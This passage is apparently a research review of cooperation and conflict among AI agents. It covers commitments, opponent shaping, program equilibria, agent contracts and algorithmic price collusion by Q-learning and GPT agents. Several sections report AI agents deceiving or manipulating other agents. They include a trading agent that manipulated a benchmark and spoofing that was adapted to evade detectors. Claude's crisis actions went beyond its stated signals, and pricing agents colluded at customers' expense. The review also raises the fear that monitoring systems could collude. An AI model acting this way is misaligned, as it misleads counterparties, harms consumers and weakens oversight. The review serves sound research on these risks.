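A developer who keeps agents with high earnings will discard this habit, but one who keeps the winner of each pair will preserve it. The effect is weaker with more agents. With ten, the spiteful agent would have 9, its victim 7 and the other eight 10 each, so a rule that kept the top half would eliminate the spiteful agent. Spite is therefore most likely to spread among few competitors, as in a market with two shops or a training method that repeatedly compares two agents.

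Agents can gain from deception even when they aren't scored relative to each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that promises to cooperate and then defects gets 1.5 if its partner believes it, while an honest agent gets 1. Unless other agents find out, selecting agents only for their earnings will favour the liar. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent trained among others with partly different goals learned to use a shared channel to manipulate them.

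Willis and colleagues simulated how users choose AI agents. They instructed Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to be either selfish or public-spirited, and the models wrote thousands of strategies for three social dilemmas. Then 512 simulated users chose among the models and instructions, tending to copy users whose agents earned more than their own. In larger groups, selfish agents came to dominate and total welfare ended up low.

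In one of the three games, players have less reason to contribute as the group grows. Each player can contribute 1 unit, which is doubled and shared equally among the group. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half a unit. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03 units, although the group still gains 1 unit overall. The players were also anonymous and could not talk, so nobody could reward or punish a particular agent.

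Selection looks less harmful when agents meet in pairs and remember each other. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had newer models write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then simulated competition between the strategies. It found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Market choice can therefore select for cooperative or exploitative agents, depending largely on whether an agent's victims can identify it and respond.

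### Paying other agents to cooperate

Multi-agent reinforcement learning, the field Dafoe and colleagues mostly came from, produced two remedies for conflict. One is *peer incentives*, in which agents learn to reward one another for cooperating.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the 2020 agenda, a player always gets 0.5 more by defecting than by cooperating. Suppose each player must pay the other 0.6 if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator now gets 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, less than the 1 from cooperating. A player who cooperates with a defector gets −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, more than the 0 from mutual defection. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does.

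The word "must" is the scheme's weak point because each player would prefer to keep its money once the other side has cooperated. The scheme therefore needs some way to make the promise binding.

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that there had "yet to be any real transfer" of such methods to language-model agents, or to real-world settings with the infrastructure they need. That is no longer quite true of payments between agents in the laboratory. Tewolde and colleagues let language models agree on contracts to pay each other depending on what each did. They compared these contracts with repeated play, seeing a partner's reputation, and handing the decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance.

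In theory, all four arrangements can make cooperation a stable choice for selfish players. In the experiments, contracts and mediators worked best, and repetition produced far less cooperation when agents faced a variety of partners. The models' stated reasons for cooperating were mostly self-interested. When the experimenters simulated selection for higher payoffs, cooperation became more common under these arrangements, whereas it usually becomes less common in an unmodified dilemma.

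This is encouraging, and it supports the view that reasoning makes models follow incentives. But it is only part of the original idea, because agents in the reinforcement-learning work had to discover whom to reward and how much, whereas *CoopEval* supplied the contract system and enforced payment. Two shopping agents from different companies would first need someone to provide such a system and enforce it.

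### Steering how other agents learn

The other remedy is *opponent shaping*, in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what others learn. Let *x* be Row's strategy, *y* Column's strategy and *V*(*x*, *y*) Row's payoff. An ordinary learner adjusts *x* to increase *V*(*x*, *y*), as if *y* were fixed. A shaper predicts Column's next learning step, Δ*y*, which depends partly on *x*, and adjusts *x* to increase *V*(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*).

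In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners often end up defecting against each other, because defecting brings a higher reward against any fixed opponent. A shaper also considers how its actions affect what the other agent learns. If the shaper always defects, the other agent will learn to defect too, but if the shaper returns cooperation for cooperation, the other agent will learn that cooperating brings a higher reward. When Foerster and co-authors introduced a method of this kind in 2018, pairs of shapers learned to play tit-for-tat. By 2025 researchers had extended the approach to more complex games and larger groups, though still with relatively simple agents.

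Shaping is hard to apply to language models because a typical deployed model does not update its parameters after each encounter, so there is no learning step to predict. A shaper could still influence what the other agent remembers of their conversation, which agents users choose next, or perhaps the data that a developer uses for the next version. These effects are slower or harder to model than the learning step in the equation.

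Researchers began trying opponent shaping on language models in late 2025, in small repeated games. The 2025 report's statement therefore needs qualifying here too, although these games are very different from a market where agents have different owners and change every few months.

It is also unclear how desirable successful shaping would be, because the equation includes only Row's payoff. A shaper will teach its partner to cooperate when that maximizes its own payoff, but it might do better by teaching the partner to accept a poor share of the gains. If the partner accepts, both may still be better off than under mutual defection, so the outcome may not count as conflict, even if the partner's principal objects to the deal.

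## Commitments, private information and rules for agents

The 2020 agenda and the 2025 report overlap most on commitments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, promised payments make cooperation worthwhile only if the players can't back out of paying. Dafoe and colleagues wanted AI researchers to find ways to make such promises binding. Hammond and colleagues wanted this too, but they also examined how the same methods can support threats.

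### Ways to make a promise stick

Some commitment devices make it expensive to break one's word, as a penalty clause does. Others make it impossible, as when an invading army burns its boats.

The 2020 agenda distinguishes *unilateral* commitments, which an agent can make alone, from *multilateral* ones, which take effect only if others consent. It also distinguishes *unconditional* commitments, which hold whatever others do, from *conditional* ones, which depend on others' actions or on events.

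Unilateral, unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because an agent only has to do something hard to undo. A large firm that adopts a technical standard, for example, gives smaller firms a reason to follow. Conditional commitments are harder to make alone, since the agent must bind itself to a whole pattern of behaviour. In human society, most conditional commitments are probably multilateral, like legal contracts.

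Several conditional promises can also together form a joint agreement. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each US state that joins promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national vote if enough other states do the same.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the condition matters. If Row commits to cooperating whatever Column does, Column defects and Row gets −0.5. Row does better by committing to cooperate if and only if Column does, because both then cooperate and each gets 1.

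Row's device can be imperfect. Suppose it works with probability *r*, and Row defects whenever it fails. Column then expects *r* − 0.5(1 − *r*), or 1.5*r* − 0.5, from cooperating, and 0 from defecting, so cooperating is better if *r* is above one third. The harder requirement is that the device must detect what Column is doing before Row has to act.

The 2020 agenda names four classes of device that rely on some social infrastructure, and all four reappear in the 2025 report:

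| Device | 2020 agenda | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| **Reputation** | A good name serves as collateral, which a cheat loses | Requires agent identifiers and monitoring, and can also back up threats |
| **Delegation** | A trusted third party or central authority decides for the agents | An AI agent can carry out its principal's commitment, which may remove people from the decision |
| **Contracts** | Legal contracts, and "smart contracts" that software executes | AI agents' contractual obligations remain legally underdeveloped |
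| **Hardware and cryptography** | Trusted chips, and tamper-proof recordings from cars' sensors | Proof that an operator is running the agent it claims to run |

Hammond and colleagues add that software can make some promises that people can't. For example, an AI system could credibly commit to erasing a secret, which people can't do because they can't choose to forget.

They also describe what can happen without such promises. According to one hypothesis, Germany's fear of Russia's growing power was a major cause of the First World War. If Russia could have credibly promised not to expand its influence, Germany might have had more alternatives to fighting.

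### Two drivers who can't turn

The game of Chicken shows how the same ability can go wrong. These are the 2020 agenda's payoffs, with Row's first:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row goes straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

With no way to commit, each driver may have to guess what the other will do. If each swerves at random half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Each then gets an average payoff of 0.75, and they crash in a quarter of games.

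If Row locks its steering wheel where Column can see it, Column swerves, because it gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by going straight. Row gets 1.5 and there is no crash. Dafoe and colleagues used this case to show how commitment can avert a disaster. The total payoff rises from 1.5 to 2, but Column is worse off than when both drivers were guessing.

If both drivers lock their wheels, both get 0.

Each driver therefore has to decide whether to commit. Suppose both swerve if neither has locked the wheel. A driver who waits gets 1 if the other waits too and 0.5 if the other commits. A driver who commits gets 1.5 if the other waits and 0 if the other commits too. These are the payoffs of Chicken again, so the drivers now play the same game earlier, when they choose whether to lock the wheel.

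Hammond and colleagues call the result a "commitment race". Each side has a reason to commit before the other does, and so before it has learned much. A cautious agent could first check whether its rival has committed, and swerve if so. That prevents the crash, but it also rewards the rival for committing first.

The agenda suggests that multilateral commitments might be safer, and this example largely supports that. Neither driver would consent to a contract that locked both wheels, but they might both agree to toss a coin for who swerves, which would give each an average of 1. The protection is weaker if one driver can make a threat before the negotiation starts, because a driver facing a locked wheel would sign any contract worth more than 0.5.

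Extortion often relies on promises as well as threats. Suppose a criminal encrypts files that are worth 100 to their owner and demands 30 to restore them. Paying makes sense only if the owner thinks the chance of getting the files back is above 30%. A device that guaranteed the criminal's honesty would therefore make the crime more profitable. Hammond and colleagues also warn that others can exploit rigid generosity. Their example is Red Lobster, a restaurant chain whose bankruptcy some people blamed on its "Endless Shrimp" offer.

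Only the crash counts as conflict in the 2025 report's sense. Column giving way after Row locks the wheel doesn't, just as one fishing fleet exploiting the other doesn't.

In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Gemini used unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, while GPT-5.2 never did. Claude's actions matched its public signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went beyond them 70% of the time in the middle range. An opponent who had come to trust its early signals would have been badly misled. The models could only signal, so it is unclear whether they would have made binding commitments if they could.

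*Surrogate goals* are a proposal for making failed threats less harmful. The principal makes its agent care about something that doesn't really matter, such as preventing other people from burning their own money. The agent treats a threat to burn money as seriously as an equally large threat to hurt its principal. The other side can then threaten to burn money instead without losing bargaining power, and the principal isn't harmed if the threat is carried out.

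*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to put this into practice with language models. Its tests also include threats to do pointless things, such as buying bubble wrap and not using it. These help distinguish a strategic response from a habit of taking any strange threat seriously. The scheme also depends on credibility, since the other side must believe the agent will respond to the substitute.

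### When nobody can step in

A commitment may be only as credible as it is hard to cancel, which gives people a reason to hand decisions to machines. The 2025 report's main example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for guaranteed nuclear retaliation. It was a unilateral, conditional commitment, the same kind that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Hammond and colleagues describe the system as automatic and largely irrevocable, which may overstate the case. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which they cite, describes a small crew in a bunker who would have made the final decision. One argument for such a system is that leaders who are sure of retaliation have less need to launch on an uncertain warning, but a false alarm that nobody could stop would have been catastrophic.

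Leaving people in charge of an automated system doesn't always prevent mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping humans in the loop in high-stakes settings and designing commitments that agents can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. Both remedies seem to undermine the commitment, since an agent isn't really committed if a human can overrule it or if it can renegotiate.

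But a commitment can still work when there is a moderate chance that someone will step in. Suppose Row has locked its wheel, but a passenger will unlock it and swerve with probability *s* if Column goes straight. Column expects 1.5*s* from going straight and gets 0.5 from swerving, so it still swerves as long as *s* is below one third. In a nuclear crisis, nobody knows *s*, and each side has reasons to misrepresent it.

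### Deals that fail because nobody knows the other's price

Agents can also miss a deal that would have suited both because one of them has private information.

Suppose a seller values a machine at 50. The buyer values it at either 60 or 100, and only the buyer's agent knows which. The seller's agent thinks the two are equally likely and can make one final offer. If it asks for 60, it is sure to sell and gains 10. If it asks for 100, it gains 50 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 25. So it asks for 100, and half the time the sale fails even though the buyer would have paid up to 60, which is more than the machine is worth to the seller.

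Nobody in this example made a mistake. A more capable seller's agent with the same information would also ask for 100. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved more generally that no bargaining procedure can guarantee efficient trade when buyer and seller each have private information about how much they value the goods. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI may not solve such problems, because the problems come from incentives rather than a lack of ability.

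The buyer's agent can't solve the problem just by saying that the machine is worth 60 to its principal. If that claim lowered the price to 55, a buyer who valued the machine at 100 would make the same claim and gain 45. The seller's agent therefore has reason to ignore the claim.

Suppose instead that buyers can prove their value, and the seller's agent commits to charging no more than 55 to any buyer who proves a value of 60. A buyer with that value then discloses it, the sale goes ahead at 55, and each side gains 5. Without the commitment, the seller could use the proof to charge 60, leaving the buyer with no gain. Disclosure works better here because the seller has committed to a price limit, which fits the 2020 agenda's remark that information and commitment problems are often intertwined.

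Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, whose work Hammond and colleagues cite, study this kind of conditional disclosure. They argue that it may be easier for AI systems than for people, partly because others could inspect the systems' code. A buyer's agent might show its actual instructions, including the highest price it may pay. But the principal could write a false limit into the instructions before showing them. The proof would have to show what the principal really wants, which the code may not contain.

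Being able to prove private information is sometimes enough to make people disclose it. Suppose used cars are worth $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000 in equal numbers, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers will pay the average, $2,000, for a car without an inspection report, so owners of $3,000 cars get reports. The remaining cars are worth $1,500 on average, so owners of $2,000 cars get reports too, and only the $1,000 cars are left without one. This is good for trade if inspections are cheap, but an owner who withholds a report for privacy will now be suspected of having one of the worst cars. An agent asked to disclose its principal's finances would be in the same position.

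Agents may also learn to create false information. The 2025 report describes an experiment in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning to make money learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and mislead other traders. In another experiment, a trading tactic called *spoofing* could be adapted to evade improved detectors, but adapting it made it less effective. Detection can therefore be useful even if it doesn't catch every case.

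### Agents that read each other's code

A program could in principle read another program before deciding what to do, whereas people can only guess at each other's intentions. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium*, introduced by Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, is a pair of programs such that neither player can do better by submitting a different one.

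The simplest example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 1 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. CliqueBot is an "if and only if" promise written in code. It is fragile, because one extra space in an otherwise identical program would make both defect.

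*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. DupocBot can therefore cooperate with programs written quite differently from itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

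Andrew Critch and co-authors showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs. One might expect the search to fail and both to defect, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on.

The explanation relies on a version of Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. Suppose S is the statement "both DupocBots cooperate". If S has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can prove this from the programs' code alone. By the theorem, it can therefore prove S, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

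In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described many results on credible commitment and transparency as "still very much theoretical in nature" and said that this kind of mutual transparency had "yet to find practical applications".

Some later work is still theoretical. Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also settled an open problem about what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect.

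They then considered a more realistic case, in which a program has only partial information about its opponent. For example, it may be able to query a deployed model without seeing inside it, or know only which company made it. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and also led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a warning, since we might want the agents to keep each other in check.

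In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84.2% of the time when the experimenters replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognising labels like "tit-for-tat".

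That would be accurate enough to support cooperation in a simple case. Suppose Row reads Column's program, predicts its move correctly with probability *a*, and copies the predicted move. If Column's program cooperates, Column expects a payoff of *a* − 0.5(1 − *a*). If it defects, Column expects 1.5(1 − *a*). At 88% accuracy, Column expects 0.82 from cooperating and 0.18 from defecting. But the benchmark used existing strategies, none of them written to fool a predictor. A program designed to look cooperative might be much harder to predict.

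Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent could see its opponent's previous program and revise its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

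The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round and later relied more on how the opponent had played. When the experimenters simulated competition between the three types in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both the honest type and the deceptive type could establish themselves. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over. Language models can therefore take part in program games, but reading code doesn't guarantee that cooperative programs will win.

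Even perfectly transparent agents could disagree about which outcome to choose. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that program equilibria can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In Chicken, one such outcome gives Row 1.5 and Column 0.5, and another gives Row 0.5 and Column 1.5.

The paper proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's strategies, which avoids formal proofs. This seems the most plausible route to practical use, though it gives up the certainty that made program equilibrium attractive. A language-model agent's behaviour depends on billions of parameters that its developer may keep secret, rather than on a few readable lines of code. Someone would still have to show that an agent is running the strategy it disclosed.

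### Contracts that language models write for themselves

Agents can also make commitments without reading each other's code, if someone else enforces them. The results of Tewolde and colleagues show how much this can help. In these averages for six language models across four social dilemmas, 0 means the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
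|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, including the records of a partner's past partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with only the partner's own record | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

Both of the best arrangements let the agents bind themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, the agents voted, and the software enforced the winning proposal. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier proof that promised payments don't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player can make them unilaterally, so later designs require the players to accept a contract before it takes effect. The proof supports the 2020 agenda's preference for multilateral commitments on grounds unrelated to coercion.

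Contracts helped some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. A contract can move payoffs from one player to another, so an agent that is confused or too generous may sign a bad one. Principals would care about this even if the total payoff was high.

In the 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues recommend norms and reputation systems partly because they could build trust without devices that are easy to misuse. But reputation was the least effective of the four arrangements tested, and more information made it even less effective. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. However, Vallinder and Hughes found that populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could sustain generosity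 through reputation, so the poor results may be due to the particular models or to how the experimenters presented the records.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom to decide what to promise. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the right colour for each move. Each player has plenty of chips in one colour but none in the other player's colour. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5.

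On some boards, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue can't. Suppose Blue needs one red chip. If they don't trade, Red takes the shortest route with its own chips and scores 70, while Blue scores 0. If Red gives Blue the chip, Red scores 65 and Blue scores 75, so Red will want something in return. If Blue transfers 20 of its points to Red, the scores are 85 and 55. Both are better off than without the trade, but Red has to give up the chip first and trust Blue to transfer the points afterwards.

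Wyse and colleagues compared three kinds of contract. In the first, software transfers chips when a player reaches an agreed square, and a player who can't supply a promised chip immediately scores 0. In the second, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and a separate model reads the whole negotiation each turn to decide whether the agreement covers the next move. The third transfers points at the end.

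The six models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, did poorly on the unequal boards. Contracts they negotiated themselves could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. But each model played only against a copy of itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents from rival companies would agree on terms. The judge, Qwen-3-235B, was also one of the models playing, and businesses in a real dispute would be unlikely to accept a judge that was the same model as one side's negotiator.

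### Identifiers, protocols and the question of enforcement

Outside the laboratory, someone has to provide a way to identify the agents, a record of what they agreed, and a penalty for breaking the agreement, as the experimenters did. Dafoe and colleagues pointed to the reputation systems on eBay and Amazon, where people can rate each other after a sale. These work less well for AI agents because their owners can easily create and delete them.

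Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner each day. If strangers trust it and it can return under a new name each time, it can earn 1.5 a day by cheating, compared with 1 by cooperating. Its new partners can't tell that it has cheated before. A permanent identifier would help, as would a deposit of more than 0.5 that the agent would lose if it cheated.

Hammond and colleagues therefore proposed unique identifiers for agents, secure protocols for communication, and ways to undo an agent's actions. An identifier lets others link a reputation or a lawsuit to a particular agent, though it isn't itself a commitment. It also requires monitoring, and the 2025 report calls for cryptographic methods that would let others check an agent's conduct without exposing its principal's private business.

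They expected companies to build some of this infrastructure without being asked, because agents that can communicate are more useful and bring in more revenue. They thought companies would be less eager to provide tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents. They also recommended minimum compatibility standards so that users don't get locked into one company's system.

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how advanced agents would communicate, and mentioned only a few recent proposals. Two prominent protocols mainly connect systems and do not make agents keep their commitments. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, gives models a standard way to reach tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, announced in April 2025, lets agents from different developers describe their abilities and pass tasks to each other.

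Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, comes closer to a commitment device. A user cryptographically signs a "mandate" that records what the agent may buy and on what terms, and the seller can later use it as evidence that the user authorised the purchase. The mandate imposes no penalties, so a buyer and seller who disagree still depend on banks, card companies and courts. The announcement also doesn't show how many agents were using the protocol by late 2026, or whether anyone had used it to enforce a promise.

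Pierucci and colleagues would base monitoring and sanctions on a "governance graph", which specifies who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how to record and review the evidence. A company could fairly easily impose such rules on its own agents. But a shop's agent and a customer's agent have no common owner, so the shop and the customer would first have to agree on who writes the rules and who collects the fines.

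## Collusion: cooperation that nobody wanted

Price competition is a Prisoner's Dilemma for the sellers. Both would earn more if both charged high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other. The binding contracts that helped language models cooperate in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments would therefore also help two shops avoid competing, and their customers would pay higher prices.

### Was this new in 2025?

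Hammond and colleagues slightly overstate the novelty of discussing undesirable cooperation, which Dafoe and colleagues had already covered in a short subsection in 2020. That subsection gave examples such as peer reviewers who ask for payment in return for a good review, and it cited the main experiment on pricing algorithms that the 2025 report relies on. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the idea of algorithmic collusion to about 2015, before either document.

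The 2020 agenda had no plan for dealing with collusion. Dafoe and colleagues asked what a social planner might do to encourage the right kinds of cooperation, but left the question open. In the 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues propose research on how to detect and prevent collusion, and on which safety methods it could defeat.

The change of status also undermines the 2020 argument that harm to outsiders is only a secondary effect of cooperation. Suppose two shops sell the same headphones, which cost them $20 a pair, to 100 customers a week who would each pay up to $30. Full competition pushes the price down to about $20. If the shops hold it at $30, they gain $1,000 a week between them, and their customers, who are the outsiders here, lose the same amount. If the higher price also stops some customers from buying, the customers lose more than the shops gain.

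Once collusion counts as a failure, more cooperative ability is no longer good in itself. All four of the 2020 capabilities can serve a cartel. A seller that understands its rival can predict how the rival will respond to a price cut, and one that can make commitments can credibly threaten a price war. A test that scores agents only by their joint payoff would give a perfect cartel the highest score, so the tester also needs to know whom else the agents affect and whether the agents ought to be competing.

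Hammond and colleagues also fear that AI systems will communicate in hidden ways, and that systems meant to check one another will collude instead.

### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Collusion is *explicit* when sellers communicate, for example by meeting to fix a price, and *tacit* when they keep prices high just by watching and responding to what the others charge.

If both headphone shops charge $30, each sells 50 pairs and earns $500 a week. A shop that charges a cent less wins all 100 customers and earns almost $1,000 that week. Suppose the other shop then sells at cost forever, so neither earns anything again. As with the two fishing fleets, let *d* be the value a shop places on next week's profit as a fraction of this week's. Holding the price is worth $500/(1 − *d*) and undercutting is worth almost $1,000, so holding is at least as good when *d* is one half or more.

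If *n* sellers share a joint profit *M* equally, holding the price is worth (*M*/*n*)/(1 − *d*) to each seller, and undercutting is worth *M*. The condition becomes *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. The minimum *d* rises from two thirds with three sellers to 0.9 with ten, because each seller's share of the collusive profit shrinks while the payoff from undercutting stays the same.

These thresholds are easier to meet than they look, because a "period" is only the time a rival takes to notice a price cut and respond. If a firm values next year's profit at 95% of this year's, it values tomorrow's profit at about 99.99% of today's. If pricing programs check one another every day, several thousand sellers could collude under the formula.

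In practice thousands of sellers don't collude, so something other than impatience must stop them. To collude, they would have to see one another's prices, settle on a price without discussing it, and keep newcomers out. As with the fishing fleets, the formula also doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, so researchers have had to run experiments to find out.

### Programs that learned to charge more

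In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two simple learning programs sell competing products in a simulated market. The programs used *Q-learning*, a form of trial and error. Each kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous period, and updated one entry after each period. With 15 possible prices, the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. They had no built-in information about the market, could not communicate, and were not instructed to collude.

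Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 is the profit from one-off competition and 1 is the profit of a monopolist who owns both firms. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning settings, and the average score for a combination was between 0.70 and 0.90. If one program cut its price, the other retaliated for a limited time, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

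The programs were very slow, though, taking 850,000 periods on average to settle down with mid-range learning settings. That is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices daily, or about 19 months for one that changes them every minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would put up with a long spell of random pricing first.

### Strategy or poor learning?

High prices alone don't prove collusion. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon raised their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million, an incident that Hammond and colleagues call "amusing and fortunately harmless". The prices resulted from bad pricing rules rather than a plan to share a monopoly profit.

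In 2008, the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning programs restricted their output, which raises prices. But the programs restricted it even more when they had no memory and considered only immediate profit. A program without memory can't punish a rival for undercutting it, and the threat of future punishment can't deter a program that ignores the future. So at least some of the high prices probably came from the programs' failure to learn how to compete.

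Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for prices that stay high because sellers expect a price cut to cost them later. Calvano and colleagues checked for this by removing the conditions that make it possible. In their market, where products differ and so a price cut doesn't win every customer, the threshold for *d* is about 0.4. When they reduced *d* from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit score fell from over 0.80 to 0.16. The limited choice of prices could account for about 0.12 by itself, and programs without memory also scored only slightly above that.

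They also checked whether either program could have done better against the other's final strategy. In about half the sessions with one typical combination of settings, neither could, and the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2%. Across all the settings, programs that played closer to an equilibrium tended to earn slightly more. If poor learning had caused the high profits, one would expect those programs to earn less.

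This reply is fairly strong, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. When Calvano and colleagues lowered *d* even further, the profit score rose a little, although in theory it should have kept falling. They think the change in *d* also affected how fast the programs learned. So flawed learning can raise prices in this market too, even if it explains only a small part of the main result.

Customers pay the same whatever the cause, but the cause matters for predicting the effect of better AI, because better learning should remove mistakes but may make a deliberate strategy more effective. Calvano and colleagues add that firms would quickly drop a program that made gross errors, so regulators have more reason to worry about programs that collude competently.

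### Petrol stations in Germany

The main real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software on a large scale in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around when the software became widely available.

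They also had to consider that stations might have adopted the software because local conditions were changing, and that those changes might have raised margins anyway. They therefore used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, since a national decision is less likely to depend on conditions in one town.

Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 9% for stations with competitors and by 28% in markets with two stations. The margin is the gap between the retail and wholesale price, so if it starts at 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise costs the driver just over 2 cents more per litre. Both figures come from Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper, which the 2025 report cites instead of the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. The abstract of the January 2021 version no longer gives the 9% figure, so the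 pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Adopting the software did not raise margins at stations without local competitors. In two-station markets, margins stayed the same if only one station adopted it and rose if both did. Hammond and colleagues leave out the result for a single adopter, although it is some of the best evidence for collusion. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, single adopters and stations without local competitors should have benefited too.

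This evidence is still indirect. Assad and colleagues inferred from prices that a station had adopted the software, and prices can't show whether two programs had learned to punish undercutting or whether someone had designed them to follow each other.

### Language models as price setters

A shop can use a language model without first giving it 850,000 periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in essentially the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention that its competitor was also a program.

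Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 periods. One version repeated that profit was the main goal. The other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Agents charged more than the competitive price with both versions. They charged more with the first than the second, which brought them close to a monopolist's profit. With the second, the average price was 1.69, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

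The second version changed the price customers paid by adding a harmless-looking reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The reminder gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first version whether undercutting usually increases sales, they answered yes all 20 times.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79. On the profit scale used for the Q-learning programs, GPT-5.2 scored 0.43 on average, with a median of 0.60. That is well above the competitive level, but GPT-4 had scored close to 1 with the same instructions. This comparison doesn't support the fear that more capable agents will collude more, though the newer agents also had a different memory system.

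Some evidence suggests that the high prices were strategic. Fish and colleagues split GPT-4's written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned price wars, nearly all of them about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Planning to avoid a price war therefore seems to raise prices, but not by enough to fully explain how high they were. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods, as a punishment strategy would require.

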